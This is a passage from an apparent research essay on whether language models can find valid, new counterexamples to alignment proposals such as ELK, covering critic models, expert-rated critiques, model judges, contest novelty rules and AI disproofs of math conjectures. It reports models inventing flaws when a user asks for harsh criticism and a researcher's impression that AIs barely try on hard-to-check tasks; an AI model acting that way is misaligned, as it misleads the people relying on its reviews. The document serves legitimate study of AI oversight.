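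People looking for flaws in summaries were shown eight of these criticisms, which they could use, edit or ignore. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. People found the planted flaws 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the criticisms people submitted valid when they had help and 73% when they didn't. The 71% measures the person and the model together, because a person had reviewed the model's criticisms first. On their own, the model's criticisms were helpful much less often than human ones.

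McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did similar work on computer code with a model called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than contractors who spent about fifty minutes on each example, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems. The two tendencies were linked, because a critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include a false one.

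McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance with a search that favoured longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which setting was best. Under the worst-case standard, a breaker should lean towards making more claims, as long as people are willing to read the false ones that result.

CriticGPT was also run on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person checked the answer, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second reviewers rated these answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The critic was useful, but about three quarters of its objections didn't persuade the second reviewer that anything was seriously wrong. Proposals that alignment researchers have discussed at length have similarly already been scrutinized.

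These models are old, and newer ones can judge a sound argument fairly when they aren't pushed to find fault. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed a sound business argument against choosing between keeping customers and finding new ones. In ten runs, it never called the argument flawed, though it mentioned vague evidence as a weakness. It praised the author for rejecting a false choice.

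The researchers then gave Opus 4.7 a saved note from an earlier conversation, in which a user tired of reassurance had asked for brutal, honest criticism. With notes of this kind, the model claimed a flaw all ten times. It now called the same move a straw man, because the author hadn't shown that anyone was proposing the choice.

Asking a model to find a counterexample pushes it to object, because a prompt such as "find the case in which this method fails" presupposes that there is one. The model's willingness to object is then weak evidence that the objection is any good. Better evidence has to come from the content of the counterexample or from a separate judge who hasn't seen the prompt.

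### Expert ratings of objections

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers material closer to alignment proposals than definitions or code. It contains short texts that argue for a position, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics, and 951 critiques of those texts. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, and the paper tests how well models reproduce those ratings.

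Cooper and colleagues include an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who rejected morality altogether could accept it. A better critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and described it as excellent.

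Like the invented counterexample to the penalty on late variables, the bad critique correctly concludes that the argument fails but misidentifies where it fails.

The experts' rating instructions separate centrality, which is how much the position depends on the claim under attack, from strength, which is how successfully the critique refutes that claim. Suppose someone argues that perfect memory makes an AI potentially dangerous, and a critique describes a harmless AI with perfect memory. The critique may refute the claim that such an AI is always dangerous, but the position is only that it is potentially dangerous, so the critique gets a low rating for centrality. Breakers and builders make this mistake when they confuse "training could produce a human simulator" with "training will produce one".

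Cooper and colleagues compared the ratings of their main rater, Emery Cooper, with those of a second expert on 209 critiques. They measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings, with half the weight on the overall score. The second expert's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139, and those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.208.

Models ranked critiques of the same position better than chance. Extra reasoning before answering slightly improved some models and slightly worsened others. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the training doesn't carry over to arguments like these.

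The experts disagreed with each other mostly because they read the position or the critique differently. They also disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position, and about whether the position had already allowed for the objection. With critiques by models, the raters sometimes had to decide whether to give credit for a correct point when the text after it showed that the model hadn't understood it.

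Discussion made raters agree much more, but it was slow. Four to six specialists rated 52 short critiques separately, then spent seven or eight hours going through their disagreements. They were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three stayed large. Some raters agreed on how strong a critique was but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This suggests that alignment experts could agree that a counterexample is valid even if they disagree about whether the proposal is worth pursuing.

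### When a model judges another model's objection

Having one model write failure stories and another judge them would avoid that expense, but the judge may overrate bad stories. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* had an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, rate critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The model gave 0.9 or higher to 29% of the critiques written by models and 10% of those written by people.

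This comparison may be flawed because the people who built the dataset used model judges to help choose which model-written critiques to include, so the bad ones that were included were partly those that fool judges. Still, the judge gave bad critiques of both kinds high average scores, 0.72 for the model-written ones and 0.62 for the human ones, so it was too generous in general.

The researchers then trained Qwen on a few hundred expert ratings. On new critiques, it no longer scored any worthless critique 0.9 or higher, and it closed about half the gap between itself and Claude Opus 4.8, a much better judge. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised a style of writing. They still expect problems if anyone trains another model to get high scores from such a judge.

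Newer models are also better judges. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques, with tests of decision theory and of whether a model's probabilities are consistent. Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Opus 5 had the top score in August, 73.6, and they estimate that a perfect performance would score about 91.

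According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the part of the index that measures judgment of critiques is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The highest achievable score is estimated at about 85 because the experts don't agree perfectly.

A correlation doesn't change if a judge adds the same amount to every rating. A judge could therefore have a high correlation and still accept far too many counterexamples, as Opus 4.5 did in the philosophy game. To use such a judge as a filter, somebody has to choose the rating above which a story is worth reading, and choosing it sensibly requires stories that experts have already rated.

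Expert ratings can also go in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues describe giving a judge their rating instructions and three rated critiques of a position, then asking it to rate a new critique of the same position. They say this gives fairly accurate ratings. For ELK, someone could do the same with the Alignment Research Center's published counterexamples, provided they added some invalid ones so that the judge saw both kinds.

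The consistency test suggests a way to check a judge's probabilities. A failure story is valid only if it meets every condition, including that its test case is consistent and that training would select the bad behaviour. The probability that the story is valid therefore can't be higher than the probability of its least likely condition. If a judge gives the story an 80% chance of being valid and, asked separately, gives its test case a 50% chance of being consistent, at least one of the answers is wrong, and a program can detect this without understanding the story.

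### From definitions to training methods

The validity rates from *The Counterexample Game* don't transfer directly to alignment proposals, because a counterexample to a definition can fail in fewer ways. Readers only have to understand the case and decide whether the word applies. A counterexample to an ELK proposal also makes claims about training and computation, which a model might get wrong even if it gets the case right. Valid counterexamples would therefore tend to be rarer.

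Two differences could instead make valid counterexamples more common for alignment proposals. A short program can check some of the claims about training, which isn't possible for a claim like "make-believe is a game." The worst-case standard also gives raters less room than the rules of the philosophy game did to reject a case as unrealistic.

Drucker's starting definitions were deliberately simple, so the 69% rate for first attacks is a poor guide to most alignment work. "An activity done for fun" is about as naive as training an AI on answers that people approve of, and a model should be able to find a flaw in either. The proposals that researchers most want to break have already been repaired several times, so the later rounds of the chains are a better comparison. In those rounds, the judge accepted between 17% and 30% of Opus's attacks.

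Newer models may well do better than these figures. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model when Drucker and Mahowald ran the experiment, but Anthropic has since released stronger ones. A stronger model might write more valid counterexamples, or it might write invalid ones whose flaws are harder to spot. The expert ratings can directly measure improvement in judging, but there is no direct measure yet of improvement in writing counterexamples. Cooper and colleagues hope to add to their index a measure of how well models argue.

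### Letting two models argue about an objection

Debate is one possible way to sort valid failure stories from invalid ones. One model would defend the story and another would look for a flaw in it. This would restore a step missing from the philosophy game, where nobody could say that an attack had failed. Nobody seems to have tested debate on counterexamples to alignment proposals. McAleese and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier debate experiments had mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. Those questions have known answers, so researchers could count how often the judge was right.

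Debate should help most when the flaw is in one place and a person can see it. In the invented counterexample about late variables, the opposing model could quote the sentence of the proposal that defines the penalty. The person would only have to compare that sentence with the story, which is much easier than finding the mismatch without help.

It would probably help less with the make-believe case, because both sides already understood the case and disagreed about what counts as a game. More argument might even make things worse, since Opus's appeal to psychologists and game theorists sounds more impressive than a rater's intuition.

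The hardest ELK counterexamples raise another difficulty, which Beth Barnes called the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. A debater can reach a wrong conclusion through a long argument, and the opponent may be unable to show where the mistake is. Suppose the two models disagree about whether a bad reporter can correct its answers with a model of intermediate size. The dispute depends on estimates of how much computation unbuilt systems would need, and the person may have no single step to check. Cooper and colleagues think the problem is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why they rate critiques for clarity.

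The opposing model could also be wrong. It has been told to find a flaw in the story, which pushes it to report one even if none exists, just as the breaker's instructions did. A person might then drop a valid counterexample because of a false reply. The models that rejected the correct Jacobian counterexample relied on miscalculations that they stated confidently.

A fair test would use failure stories whose validity experts had already settled, including some valid ones. It would compare people who read the debate with people who spent the same time reading only the story, because the extra time may account for much of any gain. Before the group discussion of the 52 critiques, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings while looking at the best model judges' verdicts. The difference between her ratings and the group's eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, but her impression was that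 the verdicts had added little beyond a second look.

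## Do models find new counterexamples or repeat known ones?

A valid counterexample is of little use to a builder who has already read it. Someone who brings a much-revised ELK proposal to a language model presumably knows about the human simulator and the robber who rigs the camera, and hopes for an objection that nobody has published. Judging whether the model has found one requires a rule for what counts as new. The Alignment Research Center had to write such a rule for its ELK contest in early 2022 because the prizes depended on it.

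### A rule with money attached

An entry won a prize if it handled every counterexample that the Alignment Research Center had already listed, so that the breaker "would need to specify something new about the test case" to defeat it. Entrants didn't have to solve ELK. The center offered $5,000 for meeting this standard and $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

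The list of known counterexamples kept growing. The center paid four people for proposals they had made before the contest, then added the counterexamples to those proposals to the list. If several entrants sent in similar ideas, the center could post a counterexample in the comments, and later entrants had to address it. An objection that was new in early January could therefore be already known by February, so a claim that a model found a new counterexample should specify which list it was compared with and the list's date.

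The rule depends on what the breaker assumes about the world, and even a clever objection may add no new assumption. Some entrants proposed to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. The center's counterexample is a human simulator whose workings are scrambled so that nobody can adapt it to another task, which removes the resemblance. This needs no extra assumption, because if simulating a human is much easier than translating honestly, a scrambled simulation can be easier too. The center gave this family of proposals honourable mentions. It paid full prizes where the breaker needed a further pessimistic assumption, for example that a reporter can feasibly hide a code in its choice of a complete, consistent story.

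The same idea gives a way to grade any counterexample against a published list:

- **Restated:** the test case and the bad behaviour are both on the list, however different the wording.
- **Variant:** the list covers the test case, but somebody had to work out a bad behaviour to suit this proposal.
- **New:** the test case needs an assumption that isn't on the list.

The scrambled simulator is a variant by this measure, and the code hidden in a consistent story was new when the contest began.

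### How often people had new ideas

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the center evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, with no prize of $50,000.

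About 90% of the submissions fell into a few families. The center lists 29 credits under six prize-winning strategies, and 16 of those credits are for one idea, training a reporter that is useful to another AI. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the organisers, but most explored approaches the organisers had already considered. The organisers wrote that they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

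In the organisers' view, the 165 entries without a prize failed to get past the existing list of counterexamples, though a few may simply have been unclear. A breaker who had memorised that list could have defeated roughly five entries in six without thinking of anything new. A model that did the same would look like an excellent breaker if it were scored only on the share of proposals it defeated.

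The organisers admitted that they made many fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The hardest calls were about variants of a counterexample. For example, a version of the story about the robber who rigs the camera defeats proposals that penalised the reporter for reading too many variables. The center described the two versions as "not technically the same counterexample, although they have identical structure", and found it a little ambiguous whether such entries deserved a prize. It rarely had to decide, because most of these entries contained other ingredients that took a more complicated counterexample to defeat.

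### Grading some real exchanges

One entrant sent the center two short proposals, was told that existing counterexamples covered them, and publicly asked how. The answers are good practice for grading.

The entrant first proposed rewarding the predictor for thinking in human concepts. The easier its internal workings were for people to study, the better it would score, so a network with recognisable neurons for diamonds and robbers would beat one without them. The center's side replied that gradient descent may find an incomprehensible network that predicts better, in which case a developer who insisted on the comprehensible one would lose out to a developer who didn't. This counterexample relies on an assumption already on the list, that gradient descent can reach knowledge that people can't reach on the same budget. It is a variant because the bad outcome is different. The safe system is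 worse, but nobody is deceived.

The entrant wasn't satisfied, because every remedy for the human simulator seems to have a drawback. The reply was that the seriousness of a drawback depends on which model it affects. If training the reporter takes a tenth as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's compute only raises the total from 110% to 120% of the predictor's. But changing how the predictor makes its predictions could make the whole system less capable.

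The same proposal drew two more objections. The first was that if the reward is for internal workings that people find interesting, the model can develop neurons that look interesting and do nothing. This uses the standard tactic of assuming that you get what you train for, but working out what the useless neurons would look like required reading the proposal, so it is also a variant. The second was that if the plan relies on the people studying the network to think of something clever, it fails when they don't. That objection applies to any plan that relies on somebody having a good idea later.

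The second proposal made the predictor build a much smaller model and scored it on how well the small model predicted and reported. The entrant hoped that imitating a person's reasoning would be hard to fit into a small model. The counterexample restates one of the listed features, that the human's model of the world can be far simpler than the predictor's. In that case, the imitation fits more easily than the honest translation.

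Another reader suggested training the reporter against a sequence of evaluators, from one who is easy to fool up to one at human level, and punishing the reporter whenever it learned to fool the current one. The reporter could learn to answer as the best evaluator in the sequence would, and would then miss whatever that evaluator missed. This counterexample is also a restatement of a known one, the diligent human simulator.

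One exchange about the consistency checks described earlier reached a case for which nobody had a counterexample ready. A bad reporter passes those checks by using a model of intermediate size to correct its answers. A reader objected that such a model would miss any attack that only the predictor understands. Someone replied that the bad reporter can do a little worse on the checks because its gains in speed and simplicity make up for it, and that even a vague guess at the humans' errors removes most of the suspicious pattern. The reader then asked about a hypothetical check on which honest translation always had the lowest expected penalty. The person replying suspected that a counterexample existed but wasn't sure the old argument would extend to this check, and thought a counterexample might need more concrete detail about how a reporter would defeat it.

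A counterexample to that last proposal would count as new, and asking a model for one would be far more informative than asking for an objection to the evaluators.

### Why models are likely to repeat

Christiano and colleagues published ELK in December 2021, and most of the counterexamples went online over the next few months. Some pages present them almost as exercises with answers. In one post, the Alignment Research Center restates other people's proposals and follows each with one or two counterexamples. The contest results group the proposals by strategy and list the counterexamples to each strategy underneath. The same material appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers summarised it in their own words.

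Models trained on large amounts of web text since then have probably seen much of this, though developers rarely publish enough about their training data for an outsider to confirm it. If a current model broke 150 of the 197 contest entries, nobody could tell how many of those counterexamples it had recalled from training. Using an older model wouldn't help, because those trained before 2022 were too weak to be worth testing.

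A model can also repeat a known objection to a proposal it has not seen. The "get what you train for" tactic is close to a template that a short program could fill in with each proposal's loss. The resulting objection would often be valid, because the tactic defeats any naive loss. A model's valid objection to a proposal with a naive loss is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the details.

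Familiar objections also take the least work to produce. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AI systems "seem to barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual ones. This is a researcher's impression from using the systems, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect if training rewards effort only where someone can score the result.

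One easy way to check for recall is to change the problem so that the published answer stops working. For example, the tester could take the penalty on late variables and stipulate that the predictor always works out what is true before what people will believe. The story of the robber who rigs the camera in advance is then no longer a counterexample. If a model gives that story anyway, it is reciting it. Dropping the story shows at least that the model took the stipulation into account, but not that it could find anything new.

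### Nobody has run the direct test

No one appears to have published a controlled test of how well language models find counterexamples to alignment proposals, for ELK or any other problem. No alignment theorist seems to have published a dated account of a model supplying a valid counterexample that experts didn't already know, though theorists may well have had such help in private.

The closest material is Cooper and colleagues' collection of rated critiques, some of which are about AI safety. Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques, and the researchers describe these as disproportionately weak. Model judges helped choose which critiques to include, so this isn't a fair estimate of what models produce. None of the rating scales measures novelty, so a critique copied from a textbook would score as well as an original one. The part of the researchers' later index that uses this dataset scores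 how well models judge critiques, but doesn't yet score the critiques they write.

*Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether models can tell a sound proposal for a machine-learning experiment from a plausible version with a methodological flaw. The failures it illustrates in frontier models include self-contradictory arguments and a mistake labelled "convention as validity", which suggests that a model took the usual method for a correct one. That habit would badly hurt a breaker. But the benchmark can only test for flaws that its makers knew how to put in.

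Anthropic gave its automated researchers faults that a benchmark could score, and contrasted these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. It made this choice partly for safety, because an automated researcher's errors can get past fallible human judges.

### Conjectures that models have refuted

Open conjectures in mathematics provide a simple test of novelty. Nobody has published a counterexample to an open conjecture, so any valid one is new, unless an earlier paper has been forgotten. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten notable conjectures that people claimed AI had disproved that year.

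The smallest case is a conjecture about deliveries. Suppose a company plans several deliveries over a network of roads and may split each one between routes. In 1999 Dinitz, Garg and Goemans showed that the company can always switch to a plan that keeps each delivery whole and raises no road's load by more than the size of the largest delivery. Goemans conjectured that it can do this without raising the total cost.

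Dmitry Rybin, a co-founder of Autokernel, asked GPT-5.6 Pro for a counterexample in July 2026. According to Happy Mag's *A layman’s guide to the ancient but basic maths problem*, the model failed at first, and Rybin's fourth prompt began "Had enough of your failure" and demanded a complete answer. The model then produced a network with seven points, nine connections and three deliveries. The cheapest plan that split deliveries cost 58, and every acceptable plan with whole deliveries cost at least 60. There are only eight possible combinations of routes, so a person can check the claim by hand. Nikitas (2026), in *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών*, also reports four prompts and describes them as short. By these accounts, Rybin gave no mathematical hints, but he chose the problem, asked for a refutation rather than a proof, and recognised which answers were failures.

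A more famous case took much more checking. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart if you place n points in the plane. With 100 points in a 10-by-10 square grid there are 180 such pairs. Finer arrangements give somewhat more, but Erdős conjectured that none gives many more, meaning that for any ε above zero the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved this. The disproof needs an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero, so confirming it means checking that proof rather than a short list of cases.

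Mathematicians therefore had to read the argument. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave several of them early access and published their reactions. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Noga Alon and others wrote a version of the proof that people had verified, and *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) reported in June that the result was correct. OpenAI released eleven preprints on central problems, including one on planar unit distances, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions survived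 revision.

The unit-distance result soon led to another, which is an example of a variant in mathematics. It concerns how many different sums and how many different products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set of n numbers (a number may be paired with itself). The set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} gives 9 sums and 14 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} gives 15 sums and 9 products. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that for a large set, at least one of these counts must be close to n². Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov refuted this for the real numbers, inspired by the unit-distance counterexample.

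Models then refuted the conjecture too, with very different amounts of help. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) discusses a transcript in which a key prompt gave the model the unit-distance proof and told it to use the same approach on this conjecture. The paper treats that as a human-guided test, which seems right, since the prompt contained the main idea. The paper's own agent had no such guidance. It ran on a public model released before the human proof, so the proof can't have been in its training data, and some of its arguments differed substantially from every public one. The experimenters did have an advantage over Rybin, because they already knew the conjecture was false.

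Some of the ten claims may not hold up. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* notes an allegation that the disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture is invalid. The conjecture covers only groups (sets with a rule for combining their elements) in which no element except the identity commutes with all the others. The AI system allegedly used a group in which infinitely many elements commute with all the others, without saying so. If the allegation is correct, the system refuted a statement that nobody had made, as the invented objection to the penalty on late variables did.

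### How much of this carries over to alignment

The refutations are strong evidence that models do more than repeat what they have read. The sum-product case is the most relevant to a breaker because it adapts the structure of one refutation to refute a different claim. If a model can do that in combinatorics, it can plausibly produce variants of the ELK counterexamples.

The case that models find new counterexamples is weaker. Rybin could reject each bad answer quickly, and a rejection gives the model information even when the prompt expresses only impatience. A theorist who asks a model for a failure story may need to read for fifteen minutes before knowing whether to reject it. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, wasn't surprised by the Jacobian refutation, because there are many polynomials to check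 and "it's not hard for machines". Blind search is too simple an explanation of that result, but persistence can help a lot when failures are easy to recognise.

The two kinds of breaker also look for different things. A counterexample in mathematics is an object of a kind the conjecture already defines, such as a network with costs on its roads. To find a new counterexample to an ELK proposal, the breaker has to invent an assumption about how an AI might store its knowledge or how a camera might fail, and persuade others to allow it, because no definition lists the permitted assumptions. The suspected error in the Connes case happened even though mathematicians had stated exactly which groups were allowed.

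Published successes also leave out failed attempts, so ten refuted conjectures could come from twenty attempts or twenty thousand. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures, so the number of attempts is known and a success rate can be calculated. A breaker's success rate would need to be measured the same way.

### A test that would settle it

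The test would begin with proposals written after the model's training data ends. Old counterexamples may still defeat these, as they did most of the contest entries, so experts would first have to discard every proposal that a counterexample on the published list defeats. At the contest's rate of 32 survivors in 197 entries, getting 40 would take about 250 submissions. It would be easier to ask a dozen theorists to write three or four proposals each and revise them beforehand until nothing on the list defeats them.

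Each author, or an invited breaker, would then write down the best counterexample they could find and keep it private until the model had finished. If the model's counterexample matches the private one, the model has reproduced an expert's discovery without having read it. If its counterexample is valid and appears in neither the private set nor the literature, the builder has learned something new. These outcomes should get separate scores, because only the second would change what the builder does next.

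The simplest comparison is with a generic objection, a "get what you train for" paragraph that somebody writes before seeing any of the proposals and then fills in with each proposal's loss. If graders accept the generic paragraph against 22 of the 40 proposals and the model's objections against 24, that is weak evidence that the model finds new counterexamples. Another comparison is with a theorist who has a fixed number of hours per proposal. Showing graders some of the model's objections next to the wrong proposal would also help catch generic ones, because those would fit the wrong proposal just as well.

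Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from their raters, but it was often obvious when a model had written one. To hide the source better, an editor could rewrite every counterexample in the same four parts: the assumption added to the test case, the bad behaviour, the reason training would select it, and the outcome. A second person would have to compare the rewrites with the originals, since an editor who understands the subject may fix a mistake without noticing.

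Graders would decide validity before novelty. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* instructs reviewers to label a proposed counterexample verified, invalid or inconclusive, and not to call it invalid only because the supplied derivation has a flaw. Both rules suit alignment, where a model may describe a real failure and give a poor reason for it. For each valid counterexample, the grader would then name the closest published one and note any extra assumption. Graders will disagree about cases with identical structure, and it would be better to report how often they disagree than to force a vote.

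The prompts and the number of retries have to be fixed in advance, because a person who says "try again" only after bad answers is helping the model choose. The sum-product transcript shows that a prompt can also supply the central idea, so the experimenters should publish every prompt.

For each of 40 proposals, a grader would read five attempts from the model, one generic objection and one counterexample from a theorist, or 280 in total. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes for a short text and its critique. At 15 minutes each, the 280 would take each grader 70 hours, and ELK counterexamples probably take longer. The proposals and private counterexamples also couldn't be reused for long, because the next generation of models might have read them once they were public.

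## What does it show when a model finds no counterexample?

The builder hopes to end with a proposal that nobody can break. Even then, Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety. In *My research methodology*, the most he hopes for is a persuasive case, backed by years of people looking for a plausible way the proposal could fail and not finding one. A language model could make many attempts in an afternoon, but its failure to find a flaw is informative only if it would probably have found one that was there.

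A model asked for a counterexample nearly always proposes one, so finding no counterexample has to mean that none of its proposed counterexamples survived checking. The detection rate is the chance that, for a flawed proposal, the model writes a valid counterexample and the checkers accept it. Suppose the model writes a valid counterexample to 70% of flawed proposals, and a model judge accepts seven in eight valid counterexamples, roughly as Opus did with the philosophical ones. The detection rate is then about 61%.

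### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 95% of proposals have a flaw, so the odds that a given proposal is flawed are 19 to 1. If the model never reports a counterexample to a sound proposal, then by Bayes' rule, finding no counterexample multiplies those odds by the share of flawed proposals whose flaws the model misses.

| Detection rate | Odds of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw |
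|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 80% | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |
| 95% | 0.95 to 1 | 49% |
| 99.4% | 0.11 to 1 | 10% |

Nobody has measured the 95% chance that a proposal is flawed, but that estimate isn't obviously too pessimistic. When the Alignment Research Center opened its contest on eliciting latent knowledge, it could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of. Someone who started at 50% would lower their estimate to 29% if a model that detects 60% of flawed proposals found no counterexample.

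False alarms weaken the evidence further. If the breaker and its checkers also reject 30% of sound proposals, the odds of a flaw after a clean result are 19 × 0.4 / 0.7, or about 11 to 1, which is a 92% chance.

### Ten runs of one model

Runs are cheap to repeat, but repetition raises the detection rate only if later runs can find flaws that earlier ones missed. If each run independently had a 60% chance of finding the flaw, ten runs would miss about one flaw in 10,000, and a clean result would leave only a 0.2% chance of a flaw. But a 60% detection rate could also mean that the model always finds six flaws in ten and never finds the other four. Ten runs would then find only what one run found, and the chance of a flaw would stay at 88%.

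Repeated runs probably add some evidence, but less than independent tests would. Suppose a proposal has a 95% chance of being flawed, and the model can never find a fifth of all flaws but finds each of the others in 75% of runs. One run then detects 60% of flaws. Ten runs detect nearly every flaw the model can find, so if they produce no counterexample, the chance of a flaw is still 79%. A thousand runs would also leave it at 79%.

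Some evidence suggests that running the same model again adds little. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, although he didn't try settings that make a model's output more varied. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from two different models.

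Using different models helps more. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 errors, the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial review tools brought the total to 93. But the models' misses were far from independent. If the nine general-purpose setups he lists had missed errors independently, together they would have missed about one error in 2,000 rather than nine in 100.

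Research on panels of model judges gives a formula for this kind of overlap. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 51 items that all nine judges got wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one.

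These figures describe voting. In a search, one model that finds a flaw is enough even if the other nine miss it, so the formula can't be applied directly to breakers. But a flaw that every model misses is equally harmful in both settings, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. A search might therefore benefit from including a weaker model from a different developer. Hossain and colleagues found that mixing frontier and open models roughly doubled the number of effective judges, though on one of the two datasets the mixture voted slightly less accurately than the three frontier models alone.

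### Planting flaws to measure the breaker

Litvak's method could also measure an alignment breaker's detection rate, by putting known flaws into proposals and counting how many the breaker finds. Nobody seems to have published such a test on alignment proposals, but work on scientific papers shows what can go wrong.

Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models found them easily. To make the test harder, he had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. In one, he removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions.

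A tester could plant a flaw in an alignment proposal and count how often the breaker notices it. For example, the tester could delete the sentence that extends the penalty on late variables to the reporter's own computation. The published ELK literature already describes this flaw, so a real test would need to plant flaws in unpublished proposals.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) use a more careful design in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They made four copies of each paper. They left one unchanged to measure false alarms and planted errors of different types, graded from subtle to blatant, in the other three. Most systems found subtle errors less often than blatant ones. On astrophysics papers, with a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 detected 60% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37% but barely changed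 GPT-5.5's. A team that changes its model or prompt therefore has to measure the detection rate again.

The detection rate also depends on the kind of flaw. In *ProReviewer* (2026), each of 115 papers had one altered finding, result or conclusion, and the best reviewing system caught only 27%. That system ran on a small model, so the kind of flaw doesn't explain the whole gap from Litvak's 71%. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers also missed major planted errors and still recommended acceptance. It would be sensible to give the same planted flaws to a few theorists, because a model that finds 60% may do better or worse than they do.

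Alignment is harder to test on because there are no sound proposals to use as clean copies. A tester can still measure detection by counting only whether the model finds the planted flaw and ignoring its other objections. To measure false alarms, a tester could use a toy vault with a handful of yes-or-no facts, small enough for a program to check every possible reporter. That would give some proposals known to work, at least in the toy.

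Tests with planted flaws probably overestimate how well a model finds real ones. When experts have revised a proposal several times, they have already removed the easy flaws, so the remaining ones are likely to be harder to find than those a tester plants.

The sample of planted flaws also has to be large, because it takes many more of them to show that a breaker is good than to show that it is bad. If a breaker finds 24 of 40 planted flaws, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, and the chance of a flaw after a clean result is still between 83% and 91%. If it finds all 40, it could still be missing 7% of such flaws, and the chance of a flaw after a clean result could be as high as 58%. To bring that chance down to 10%, the breaker would have to find about 510 planted flaws in a row.

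### When models play both sides

A team could have one model write and revise a proposal while another looks for counterexamples, and stop when the second model finds none. But this loop will eventually stop even if every version of the proposal is flawed. If the second model catches a flaw in 60% of rounds, the loop ends within ten rounds more than 99% of the time, and after two and a half rounds on average. So reaching the end of the loop is almost no evidence about the proposal.

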